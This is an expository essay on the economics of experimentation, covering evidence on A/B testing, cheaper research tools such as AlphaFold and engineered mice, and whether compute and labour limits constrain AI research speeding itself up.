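Measuring whether testing helps a whole company is harder, because nobody assigns companies to it at random. Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, followed 35,000 start-ups week by week from 2015 to 2018, recorded when each adopted an A/B testing tool, and compared adoption with page views and new products. At the start, 7.6% of the companies used such a tool, and about 17% adopted one over time.

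Adoption of A/B testing was associated with 11% more page views and a 9% to 18% higher rate of new products. Companies that adopted it also tended to have more weeks with no page views and more weeks with over 100,000. Younger start-ups tended to fail faster and older ones to grow. Koning and colleagues attribute this to the information tests provide, which leads founders with a bad idea to give up sooner and those with a good one to invest in it. The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance*, reports a 30% to 100% improvement in page views after a year of use.

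The timing of adoption helps separate the effect of testing from lasting differences between companies, such as better founders, but not from other changes that happen at the same time. A start-up that has just raised money or hired an experienced product manager might adopt a testing tool and also grow faster because of the money or the new hire. Companies may also start testing because their traffic is rising, since tests need visitors.

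The sample-size formula gives another reason for doubt. With a 5% conversion rate, a start-up with 100,000 visitors a week would need over a year to detect a 1% relative gain (from 5% to 5.05%), and most start-ups have far fewer visitors. If testing did help, it probably helped by revealing a few large effects, or by encouraging founders to try more ideas. The higher rate of new products fits the second explanation. Page views are also only a proxy for commercial success, since a start-up can attract more visitors without earning more money.

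### Continuous deployment and the DORA surveys

A company can't test a change on its users until the change is live. Software companies used to collect changes and release them together every few months. Under continuous deployment, each change goes live as soon as it passes a set of automated tests, which can happen many times a day. Programmers then find out if they have broken something while they still remember what they did. The fault is also easier to find because each release contains only one change. If one change in a release of 500 is faulty, finding it by repeated halving takes up to nine rounds of tests.

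DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme at Google Cloud, has studied software teams for more than a decade. It surveys them on how often they release software, how long a finished change takes to reach users, and how often a release causes a failure that they have to fix. The first two measure throughput and the third measures stability.

Such surveys can show which practices tend to occur together, but not which causes which. Good teams may release often because they are good, or they may have become good by releasing often. The same person usually answers all the questions, so an optimist may overstate both the team's use of new tools and its results.

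DeBellis, Storer and colleagues (2025) surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals for the *DORA 2025 State of AI-assisted Software Development Report* and concluded that AI mainly amplifies an organisation's existing strengths and weaknesses. Harvey (2025), in *DORA 2025*, reports that AI improved throughput but often reduced stability. The previous year's survey had linked AI use to lower throughput as well as lower stability. Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the change was "not a huge improvement". The report gives effects in standard deviations, so a company can't use it to predict how many more releases to expect.

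Whether higher throughput makes up for lower stability depends on how much harm failures do. Suppose a team goes from ten releases a week, one of which fails, to 15, of which three fail. It delivers 12 working changes instead of nine, but has to repair three failures instead of one. That may be a good trade for a photo-sharing app but a bad one for a bank.

DORA published another report in May 2026, on the financial return from AI. According to the podcast episode *What the DORA AI ROI Report Really Says* (DevOps Paradox, 2026), it found that productivity dips for the first one to three months before it rises. Developers' impressions of AI's benefits can also change quickly. The software company Atlassian found that 26% of developers in 2026 said AI saved them at least ten hours a week, down from 68% a year earlier, according to IT Masters Mag's *Atlassian*. Developers may be spending more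 of the saved time on checking AI-written code, or they may have become harder to impress. Atlassian warns that its figures record perceptions and don't establish causes.

### Stopping early

Many experimenters watch the results come in and stop the test as soon as the new version is significantly ahead. The 5% false-positive rate applies only if they look once, at the end. If they look ten times at equal intervals and stop at the first significant difference, a change that does nothing will appear to have an effect about 19% of the time.

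The simplest remedy is to fix the length of the test in advance. Kohavi and Linowski's group set a length of six weeks before testing rounded buttons on the website of the theme park SeaWorld Orlando, and kept to it. Some testing platforms instead calculate "always-valid" p-values, which allow for repeated looks at the data but usually need more visitors to detect the same effect. These p-values can still be confusing. During the SeaWorld test, the platform's reported confidence rose and fell, although according to its documentation it should only have risen.

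### Overestimating winners

The SeaWorld test was part of an attempt to check a 2023 study, which had reported that changing square buttons to rounded ones raised clicks by 55%. That study had only 919 visits, so a lift had to be about 50% to count as significant. Any significant improvement it found would therefore greatly exaggerate a realistic effect. Kohavi and colleagues repeated the comparison on three websites with more than seven million users in total and estimated a lift of 0.21%, which could have been chance.

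When a company selects the changes that scored best, their measured gains tend to be exaggerated, because those changes are more likely to have been lucky. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019), in *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, describe how to use the results of past tests to correct each new estimate. Suppose past true effects followed a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.3%, and a new test has a standard error of 0.6%. The best estimate of the true gain is then 0.3² / (0.3² + 0.6²), or a fifth, of the measured gain, so a measured gain of 2% would shrink to 0.4%. If the distribution of past effects has a fat tail instead, very large results shrink by less, because they are more likely to be real.

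Companies can also repeat the test. In a comment on *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, Ron Kohavi says Airbnb's search team set its significance threshold at 0.01 and repeated any test whose p-value fell between 0.01 and 0.10. Repeating a borderline test doubles the time to an answer, but it is an easy way to avoid building on false results.

### Short-term gains and long-term value

An experiment can randomly assign real users and still use the wrong metric. One Bing experiment had a bug that showed people very poor search results. Searches per user rose by more than 10% and revenue per user by more than 30%, because people had to search again and clicked on more advertisements. A company that judged the change by those numbers would have kept it and probably lost users over the following months.

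Azevedo and colleagues report that Bing's engineers consider measures of long-term use more important than the share of successful searches, but base most decisions on short-term metrics because the long-term ones hardly move. Fast tests on real users therefore still rely partly on proxies. In the tests the paper studied, one long-term metric had a standard error more than five times that of the main short-term metric, so measuring it as precisely would take about 30 times as many users. The estimated tail exponents of the two long-term metrics were also about 4, so by the paper's rule Bing should judge those metrics with a few large tests.

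In 2019, Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang proposed a partial remedy called a surrogate index, which combines several short-term measures into a prediction of the long-term outcome, based on how they were related in past records. Suppose each extra visit in a customer's first week raises the chance of still subscribing a year later by five percentage points. If a new version brings an average of 0.2 extra visits, the company can predict a gain of one point without waiting a year. When Athey and her colleagues tried the method on a job-training programme in California, they could estimate its effect on employment over nine years using employment in the first year and a half.

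The method assumes that the change affects the long-term outcome only through the short-term measures, and that the relationship between the two stays the same. If the extra visits came from irritating notifications, the index might predict a gain in subscriptions that doesn't happen. The heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths failed in the same way. To find out whether an index is reliable for a new kind of change, a company has to run some tests for the full year and compare the results with the predictions.

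## What happens when research tools become cheaper

The start-ups that adopted A/B testing chose when to adopt it, so it is hard to tell whether the testing or something else made them grow. Economists who study science face the same problem, because laboratories that buy better instruments are often already doing well. So they look for natural experiments, in which an outside event makes a tool cheaper for some researchers but not others.

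Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose scientists publish 100 papers a year using one kind of laboratory mouse and 100 using another, and the first kind then becomes cheaper. A few years later, they publish 130 papers a year with the first kind and 110 with the second. Economists use the second kind to estimate what would have happened without the price drop, and attribute the extra growth of about 18% to the lower price.

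This assumes that the lower price did not affect research on the second kind of mouse. But suppose each kind would have appeared in 120 papers without the price cut, and researchers switched to the cheaper mouse for ten papers that would have used the other. The counts would again be 130 and 110, but the total would not have changed. The method is therefore much better at showing which kind of mouse researchers chose than whether they did more research.

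### Mice and cell cultures

Biologists often study human diseases in mice with altered genes. In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled the patents on two ways of making them. The Onco method inserts genes that make a mouse prone to cancer, and the Cre-lox method turns off a gene in a chosen tissue or organ. Few universities signed DuPont's licence, which required academics to report on their experiments every year, limited their freedom to share mice with colleagues, and gave the company a claim on revenue from any resulting product.

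The US National Institutes of Health persuaded DuPont to drop these terms for academics using Cre-lox mice in 1998 and Onco mice in 1999. Researchers could then order the mice from the Jackson Laboratory, a non-profit supplier, under a simple free licence. In *Of Mice and Academics*, Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009) compared these mice with two kinds that had been freely available all along. They counted how often later papers cited each of more than 2,000 journal articles that first described a new mouse. About a tenth of the articles described mice that the agreements covered.

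Citations to those articles rose significantly compared with the rest. Most of the extra citations came from researchers or institutions that had not cited the mouse before, and the citing papers covered many topics that nobody had previously studied with it. The type of research that increased depended on the old restrictions. Cre-lox mice had been hard to get at all, and their extra citations came from basic research. Biologists could already get Onco mice but risked a legal dispute if they used them for applied work, and the extra Onco citations came from applied research. This pattern makes it more likely that the agreements caused the change. Murray and colleagues (2016) add, in the published version, that scientists kept creating new mice at least as often as before, so weaker patent rights apparently did not discourage them.

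The study's main weakness is that citations measure how much attention a mouse received, not whether the research was good or whether its authors would have done equally useful work with a different mouse.

In "Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants" (2011), Jeffrey Furman and Scott Stern studied the effect of making research materials easier to obtain. A biologist who wants to build on a published result often needs the same bacterial strain or cell line, and needs to be sure it is the right one. Biological resource centres store such materials, check their identity and supply them to anyone qualified. Sometimes a centre takes over a collection years after scientists first described its contents, for reasons unrelated to the quality of the materials. Furman and Stern compared citations to the original articles before and after these transfers with citations to similar articles whose materials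 had not moved. The transfers raised citations by more than half.

Stern told MIT News that such centres lower the cost of the next generation of results and make them more precise. Citations alone can't confirm the gain in precision. A transfer may also make a material better known or more trusted, which could raise citations even if nobody saved money.

### Sensors, satellite images and rented computers

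In November 2010 Microsoft released the Kinect, a $150 accessory that let people play video games by moving their bodies. Within days, hobbyists had connected it to ordinary computers. Researchers in computer vision and robotics now had a cheap device that tracked moving people, a task that had required much more expensive equipment or a lot of specialist programming. They couldn't have planned for this, since Microsoft had designed the Kinect for games.

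Furman and Teodoridis (2020), in *Automation, Research Technology, and Researchers' Trajectories*, followed computer scientists and electrical engineers before and after the Kinect's launch. They used software that sorts papers by topic to measure how far each researcher moved from earlier work. Researchers produced more papers and turned to more varied and more distant topics, and the change was larger among those who had never worked on motion sensing. However, a team that added a Kinect to an old project would start using new vocabulary, so the software might overstate how far the team had moved. In an earlier paper on the same event, Teodoridis studied how cheap sensing affects the make-up of research teams, particularly whether they still need a specialist.

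Landsat, a NASA programme, has photographed the Earth's surface from orbit since 1972. In the 1980s the US government handed sales of the images to a private company, which charged up to about $4,400 per image and restricted sharing. After the government took the programme back, the price fell to about $600. In *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020) studied how easier access affected research, using about 24,000 publications by more than 34,000 authors on almost 3,000 places. As access became easier, researchers published more and better work using the images. Those in poorer countries and at lower-ranked institutions gained most, and they studied places that earlier work had neglected. But the computers needed to process the images also became much cheaper in those years, which would have helped the same researchers.

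A similar change reached software companies in 2006, when Amazon began renting out computing power in small amounts. A start-up no longer had to buy servers before it knew whether anyone wanted its product. Ewens, Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2018), in *Cost of Experimentation and the Evolution of Venture Capital*, compared investment in the kinds of start-up that benefited most with investment in others. They found that investors responded with a "spray and pray" approach, giving small sums and little supervision to more companies and expecting to abandon more of them.

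Investors also shifted money towards products whose prospects they could judge from a quick, cheap early test. Complex technologies, whose first experiments cost more and reveal less, got a smaller share. So cheaper experiments in one field can draw money away from fields where experiments are no cheaper. But smartphones and app stores also arrived soon after 2006 and made software more attractive to investors, so it is hard to say how much of the shift was due to cloud computing.

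### Laboratories that lost their equipment

Baruffaldi and Gaessler (2021), in *The Returns to Physical Capital in Knowledge Production*, studied the opposite case, in which tools became scarcer because of laboratory fires, floods or explosions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment and materials, which they had built up over years for their own research, published substantially less and did not catch up. Those who lost only general equipment soon recovered. Scientists in older laboratories, whose equipment was probably out of date, were more likely to change research direction and recover. Custom equipment seems to give scientists a reason to keep working on the questions it was built for.

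Waldinger (2016), in *Bombs, brains, and science*, found that losing equipment had a smaller effect. He compared German and Austrian university departments that had suffered different amounts of Allied bombing and lost different numbers of scientists to Nazi dismissals. Losing 10% of a department's physical capital lowered its output by 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect didn't last. Losing 10% of its scientific talent lowered output four times as much, and the effect lasted for decades.

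The two studies may not conflict, because bombing destroyed whole buildings whose contents were mostly replaceable, and much of the science of the 1940s needed little special equipment. A fire disrupts work for months and can destroy samples and notes, so both studies may overstate the value of the equipment itself. Neither measures the effect of giving a laboratory more equipment than it already had.

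### Free predictions of protein structure

A protein is a chain of small molecules called amino acids, and the shape it folds into largely determines what it does. Finding that shape by experiment takes months or years and can cost $100,000 or more. AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind program, predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence. In July 2021 DeepMind released about 365,000 predictions for free, and a year later it released more than 200 million, covering nearly every known protein.

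*How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) compares proteins whose structures had already been solved by experiment, for which a prediction added little, with unsolved proteins. About 8% of the 546,646 proteins in the study were solved. After the release of the predictions, papers on the biology of unsolved proteins rose by 16% to 25% relative to papers on solved ones, and by 35% to 40% by 2024. Solved proteins had started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the study compares growth rates instead of paper counts.

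Hill and Stein also checked whether the extra papers cited AlphaFold. By 2024, about 2% of all protein papers did, and papers on unsolved proteins cited it about 50% more often than papers on solved ones. This difference supports their explanation, but the overall share is surprisingly low. If AlphaFold caused a 35% rise, about a quarter of the papers on unsolved proteins in 2024 would not exist without it, roughly ten times as many as cite it. Many biologists probably look up a prediction without citing it, but the gap is large enough that other causes may have contributed to the rise.

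A second test used the fact that DeepMind made no predictions for proteins shorter than 15 amino acids. Research on slightly longer proteins rose about 14-fold relative to research on these shorter ones. The estimate for 2024 ranges from twofold to 200-fold, so it supports the direction of the effect but leaves its size very uncertain.

Laboratories went on determining structures by experiment and depositing them in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive, at about the same rate as before. One reason is that a prediction is a proxy test. Hill and Stein cite a comparison in which about 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of place. AlphaFold also tends to predict a protein's default shape, while a drug designer may need to know its shape with a drug attached.

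Experimenters used AlphaFold's predictions to speed up their own work. X-ray measurements don't fully determine a protein's shape, so the easiest method starts from the known structure of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers used this method about 40 percentage points less often for proteins with no similar known structure. By early 2024 the gap was under ten points, because they could start from a prediction instead.

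Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, compared 530,495 proteins by how much of each one AlphaFold had predicted with high confidence. Experimental structures rose by 41% for fully covered proteins relative to those with no coverage, and follow-up structures of already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not rise, and most of them were of close relatives of solved proteins. Laboratories produced more structures of proteins in new shapes or attached to other molecules, and fewer from unfamiliar families. Mohnen and Gans worry that AlphaFold could therefore leave later AI systems, which learn from these structures, with more data but less variety.

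The two studies' findings are partly compatible because one counts papers and the other counts structures. With a good predicted structure, a biologist can investigate what an unfamiliar protein does without first solving its structure experimentally. Papers can therefore spread to new proteins while solved structures concentrate on familiar ones.

The two papers are harder to reconcile on the number of structures. Hill and Stein saw neither a clear rise in the total nor a shift towards proteins that AlphaFold predicts well, which a 41% relative rise should have produced. Some of the difference may come from counting. When a team deposited the same protein several times on one day, perhaps with a different compound attached each time, Hill and Stein counted it once. But they got similar results when they counted every deposit. Both papers are recent drafts, so their estimates may change.

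Other early work is also divided. Sun, Choi and Yin (2026) argue in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* that AlphaFold widened the range of research. Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou (2025) find in *AI-qualizing Science* that AlphaFold helped lower-ranked universities get a larger share of papers into top journals.

AlphaFold has not yet visibly changed drug discovery. Hill and Stein found no relative rise in published tests of whether drug-like compounds bind to proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests private. But a company also learns little from a structure about whether the protein matters in a disease, which biologists have to establish through slower experiments.

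### A study that MIT disowned

The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) says that a November 2024 paper on AI and research used data that cannot be trusted. The paper had appeared to give the clearest evidence yet that AI speeds up research, and economists and journalists cited it widely. Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a PhD student in economics at MIT, wrote that a large American company had given an AI tool for designing materials to randomly chosen groups of its more than 1,000 researchers at different times. Researchers with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials (quoted in The Decoder's *MIT says a high-profile AI productivity study used data that cannot be trusted*). The random assignment would have made this stronger evidence than any of the natural experiments on AlphaFold.

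MIT reviewed the paper after complaints about its integrity. MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025) states that the university has "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". MIT asked the server hosting the paper to mark it as withdrawn and contacted the journal where Toner-Rodgers had submitted it. He is no longer at MIT. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, the two MIT economists thanked in the paper, said that nobody should rely on its findings in academic or public discussion.

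MIT did not publish the details of its review, citing student privacy, so outsiders can't tell whether any part of the paper is sound. The 44% figure shouldn't count even as weak evidence, because nobody can say what it measures. Discrediting the figure doesn't show that AI fails to help materials scientists. Forecasts and reviews written between November 2024 and May 2025 may have used it, so it's worth checking whether their conclusions depend on it.

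### Newcomers, variety, volume and quality

The studies use different measures, so their effects can't be ranked exactly, but the arrival of newcomers seems to be the largest and most consistent change. Newcomers wrote most of the extra papers on engineered mice, and the Kinect and Landsat images also helped people most if they had been outside the field or short of money. Price cuts probably mattered less to established researchers because they had already paid for the tool or found a way around its price.

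The variety of research usually increased as well, probably because newcomers brought their own questions. The evidence on AlphaFold is mixed, perhaps because AlphaFold is not equally useful for all research. Biologists can use a cheap mouse to study almost any question that mice are suited to, but AlphaFold learned from existing structures, and its predictions are more reliable for some proteins than for others.

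In most cases, more work used the tool after it became cheaper, but the total amount of research may have risen much less, since some researchers would otherwise have written about something else. The studies also share a selection problem, because economists tend to study tools that became popular, and there are no papers to count for a cheap tool that nobody used.

There is least evidence about the quality of research. Nagaraj and colleagues report an improvement, but they rely on citations and journal rankings, which are rough measures of quality. The chemistry blog post *Data Are Getting Cheaper* gives a discouraging example. Chemists who publish a new reaction usually show that it works on a range of starting materials. In the journal *Organic Letters*, the average number of these examples per paper rose from 17 in 2009 to 40 in 2021, yet an editorial by the chemist Marisa Kozlowski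 found that the papers contained about as much information as before. Chemists had apparently used cheaper experiments to add near-identical examples.

### Cheaper tests and quicker tests

Most of these events changed the price of a tool or who had the right to use it. Any effect on turnaround time was indirect, as the table shows.

| Tool | What became cheaper | What became quicker |
|---|---|---|
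| Engineered mice | Licence and access | Getting the mouse |
| Resource centres | Finding and checking a sample | Getting the sample |
| Kinect | The sensor | Building and programming the equipment |
| Landsat | Images and permission to share them | Little |
| Cloud computing | Starting up without servers | Getting a computer running |
| AlphaFold | A protein's approximate structure | The result itself |

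Murray and colleagues say that developing a new mouse from scratch probably took at least 18 months. If the experiments that follow take two years, ordering the mouse instead cuts the first project from 42 months to 24. A second project with the same mouse still takes two years, because the animals grow and fall ill at the same pace. The time is saved only at the start, so it helps people entering a field more than people already working in it.

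AlphaFold is the only case in which the result itself arrives much sooner. In Hill and Stein's data, the median time from collecting measurements to depositing an experimental structure was 11 months, whereas a biologist can now look up a prediction in seconds. But the cost fell just as sharply, so we can't tell from these studies whether biologists responded to the speed or the price.

To isolate the effect of speed, economists would need an event that shortened the wait for results without changing the price or the kind of test. Grants of computing time might come close, and economists could compare laboratories that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one. But the winners might use the extra computing time to train larger models instead of getting their results sooner.

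## What limits research once experiments are fast

Faster results help a laboratory only while waiting for them limits its progress. Amdahl's law gives the maximum gain if the rest of the work stays fixed. In practice, a laboratory short of computing time can hire people to plan its experiments more carefully, and one short of people can run more experiments and think less about each. Economists have tried to measure how well computing and labor can replace each other in AI research, where computers run the experiments and AI systems have begun to do some of the researchers' work.

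### Swapping researchers for computing power

The elasticity of substitution measures how much a firm changes its mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose researchers' wages double relative to the price of computing. If a laboratory responds by using twice as much computing per researcher, the elasticity is 1. If it uses four times as much, the elasticity is 2. If it keeps the same mix, the elasticity is 0.

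The elasticity also determines what happens when only one input grows. Economists often write research output as

F = (½Kᵖ + ½Lᵖ)^(1/p), where p = (σ − 1)/σ.

K is computing power, L is labour and σ is the elasticity. The formula reduces to the smaller of K and L at σ = 0, and to the square root of K × L at σ = 1. The table starts from one unit of each input and shows the factor by which output grows when the laboratory adds researchers but no computing power.

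| Elasticity | Ten times the researchers | Unlimited researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2.00 |
| 1 | 3.16 | no limit |
| 2 | 4.33 | no limit |

At an elasticity of zero, the extra researchers have no experiments to run and add nothing. Between zero and one they help, but only up to a ceiling. Above one, either input can make up for a shortage of the other. Because the formula weights the two inputs equally, the table also applies to a laboratory that runs ten times as many experiments with the same staff. If the elasticity is 0.5, that laboratory will never do more than twice as well as before, however fast its experiments become.

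### Two answers from the same data

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this elasticity for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They wanted to know whether AI systems that do AI research could speed up progress without more chips. If the elasticity is below one, even an unlimited supply of these systems would soon be held back by how many experiments they could run.

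For each company and year, they compared computing power per employee with the ratio of wages to the price of computing. Their data cover 27 company-years, although the years they list by company total only 25. As computing became much cheaper relative to wages, the companies used far more of it per employee. The estimated elasticity is 2.58, so when wages double relative to the price of computing, a company uses about six times as much computing per employee. By this estimate, researchers and computing power are good substitutes.

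But AI researchers often need to test ideas on models nearly as large as the best current ones, and those models keep growing. Whitfill and Wu therefore also estimated a version in which the input is the number of experiments near the largest size, calculated as research computing divided by the computing used for training. The estimated elasticity was −0.10. Negative values are impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers don't help without extra experiments.

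Whether computing seems able to replace researchers depends on whether it is measured in calculations or in experiments, because calculations got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. Suppose the price of a calculation falls to a tenth, the largest model needs 100 times as many calculations, and wages double. A full-size experiment now costs ten times as much. Suppose also that computing's share of the laboratory's research budget rises from 50% to 80%. Measured in calculations, the laboratory is spending a larger share on an input that became cheaper, as it would if computing could replace researchers, but measured in experiments, that input became more expensive, and the laboratory is spending as it would if its researchers could not do without it.

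The data are too weak to settle which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company in every year used one third as much for research as for training, a ratio taken from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Using the wrong value would do little harm if the ratio really were constant, but a constant ratio means that the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. The −0.10 estimate therefore shows only how headcount moved with relative wages when the size of training runs is held fixed, and provides no independent information about experiments. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

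The other inputs are rough too. The headcounts include operations and product staff, not just researchers. Wages come from financial statements for DeepMind up to 2023 and OpenAI up to 2018, and otherwise mostly from job advertisements, salary websites and news reports. Whitfill and Wu also had to guess which chips each company was using. When they changed how they calculated the price of computing, the estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, which would make researchers and computing complements instead of substitutes. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but this one removes the evidence that people can easily replace computing.

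The need for large experiments also depends on how well researchers can learn from small ones. If experiments at a thousandth of full size predicted full-size results, a laboratory could run a thousand of them for the price of one full-size run. Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed gain like this wouldn't change the elasticity. AI systems that kept getting better at extrapolating from small runs would loosen the limit, though the speedrun showed that some methods work only in small models.

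### Where the computing power goes

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024. Only about $500 million, or 10%, went on the final training runs of models it released. The rest went on experiments, basic research, producing artificial training data and similar work. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites similar estimates for Chinese companies and for the OLMo 3 family of open models.

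These figures differ greatly from the ratio that Whitfill and Wu assumed, although part of the gap may come from different definitions of training. The ratio also changes over time. Epoch AI projected that OpenAI's spending on research and development computing would rise to about $9 billion in 2025, yet it thinks GPT-5's final training run used less computing than GPT-4.5's.

A company that uses nine tenths of its research computing for work other than final runs evidently values experiments highly, but we can't tell from that share whether it is seeking faster experiments, more of them or larger ones. The laboratories are also moving some computing power from experiments to AI workers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Since a share can't exceed 100%, it must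 have started at 1% or less, but OpenAI's statement doesn't give its present level.

Over a longer period, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, weight computing at 0.2 and labour at 0.8. These weights are output elasticities, which measure how much output rises when one input rises by 1% and the other stays the same. With a weight of 0.2, ten times as much computing raises output only 1.6-fold. The weights don't measure how easily computing can replace labour, because Douglas and Verstyuk chose a formula in which the elasticity of substitution is always 1.

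Douglas and Verstyuk took the weights from the share of income that American research organisations pay to their staff, about 80%, rather than fitting them to AI progress. The weights help to explain why AI patents and papers doubled only every ten years while computing power doubled every two. If the workforce had stayed the same size, computing that doubled five times in a decade would have doubled output once. But scores on machine learning tests doubled every two and a half to three years, much faster than the weights imply. Salaries also take a smaller share of spending at today's leading AI companies, about a third of the cost of developing a large model according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. By the same reasoning, labour's weight there would be about a third, and doubling the number of researchers would raise output by 26% instead of 74%.

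### Whether AI research can speed itself up

Cunningham and colleagues list several inputs that could hold back AI research even if AI systems did much of the thinking. These are good data, human labour for whatever the AI systems can't do, and computing power to run experiments, run the AI workers and train the next model. They avoid estimating each one by asking how much more research a laboratory gets done when its AI systems improve by a given amount.

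Cunningham and colleagues measure improvement with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7. The index rises by about 6.5 points each time the effective computing behind a model grows by a factor of 2.7. The researchers also assume that research effort and the efficiency of AI software both triple every year, so a given percentage increase in effort eventually brings an equal percentage increase in efficiency. Without extra people or chips, progress can then keep accelerating only if each point on the index raises research productivity by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

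To estimate the actual figure, they used a survey in which Anthropic's engineers said AI made them four times as productive. The index had risen 16 points since early 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, which is below the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. A broader METR survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point.

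The 15% threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that AI software becomes ten times more efficient each year, counting every stage of development. Using that estimate in their formula lowers the threshold to about 7%, which the 9% would exceed. But if research effort has grown faster than threefold since the laboratories began running AI workers on a large scale, the threshold is higher than 15%. The calculation gives a reasonable idea of what to measure, but it can't yet show whether AI research is above or below the threshold.

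In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates two kinds of improvement in AI systems. Capability is the share of research tasks the systems can do, and efficiency is how much work they get done on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. If only capability improves, the laboratory has to spread the same computing power over more tasks. Tadepalli estimates how many times each one doubles when total research effort doubles, and progress keeps accelerating only if both numbers exceed one.

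The estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Tadepalli drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times, and both numbers exceeded one in 49% of draws. He cautions that this is not the probability of such an acceleration. The model assumes an elasticity of 0.61 between research tasks and deliberately leaves out the computing needed for experiments. Adding another scarce input would presumably lower the 49%, so the result is best read as the outlook for AI research if experiments were never the bottleneck.

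Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories could learn more by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing. That would be expensive, and it would be much cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both.

### More code than people can check

Programming offers better data, because companies record each step between writing code and releasing it. It also shows what happens when one step suddenly takes much less time. Programmers save their work in small bundles called commits and combine these into a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews before it becomes part of the product.

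Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread. The table shows the combined effect of adopting autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone.

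| Measure of output | Size relative to similar developers without the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking effect to the human work needed at each step, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort at the next. At that elasticity, in the earlier table, even unlimited code raises output by only 26% if code and human effort count equally at the start. They also found more new apps in app stores but no rise in total use of new apps, so either the extra apps are poor or users haven't found them yet.

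These developers, like the start-ups that took up A/B testing, chose when to adopt the tools, so the tools may not explain the whole effect. The data also leave out most software that companies write for their own use. The number of releases may understate the benefit, since a single release can contain more improvements than before.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the same problem inside one software company. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they completed within a year. The study covered 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers. Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 by April 2026, a 2.09-fold increase. Comparing each developer with colleagues in the same month gives a more cautious estimate of 1.46-fold. Two stricter methods gave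 smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

The company as a whole produced 3.1 times as many pull requests but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

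The company met its target partly by replacing a slow human check with a fast automated one. Like the proxy tests in drug research, the automated check is useful only if it catches the faults that matter. The share of changes that developers later had to undo stayed flat, which is reassuring. But that measure misses security flaws, as well as code that works today but may be hard to maintain in three years.

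### Knowing which experiment to run

Automated review can replace some human work, but someone still has to decide what is worth building or testing. AI researchers call this judgement "research taste". To see how much it can help, suppose a laboratory has 1,000 ideas whose true values follow a bell curve, and it can test only 100. If it picks them at random, the best will average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. If researchers first rank all the ideas, and their rankings have a correlation of 0.5 with the true values, the best of their top 100 will average about 3.1. To do as well by picking at random, the laboratory would have to test about 650 ideas, or 6.5 times as many. Even a correlation of 0.25 is equivalent to testing about three times as many ideas.

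Good judgement about which of 1,000 ideas to test loses its value if tests become cheap enough to try them all, since the laboratory would find the best one anyway. It is worth most when tests are expensive, as with training runs that take weeks on thousands of chips. Cheap experiments can therefore replace judgement in choosing from a list of ideas, but they can't add ideas to the list.

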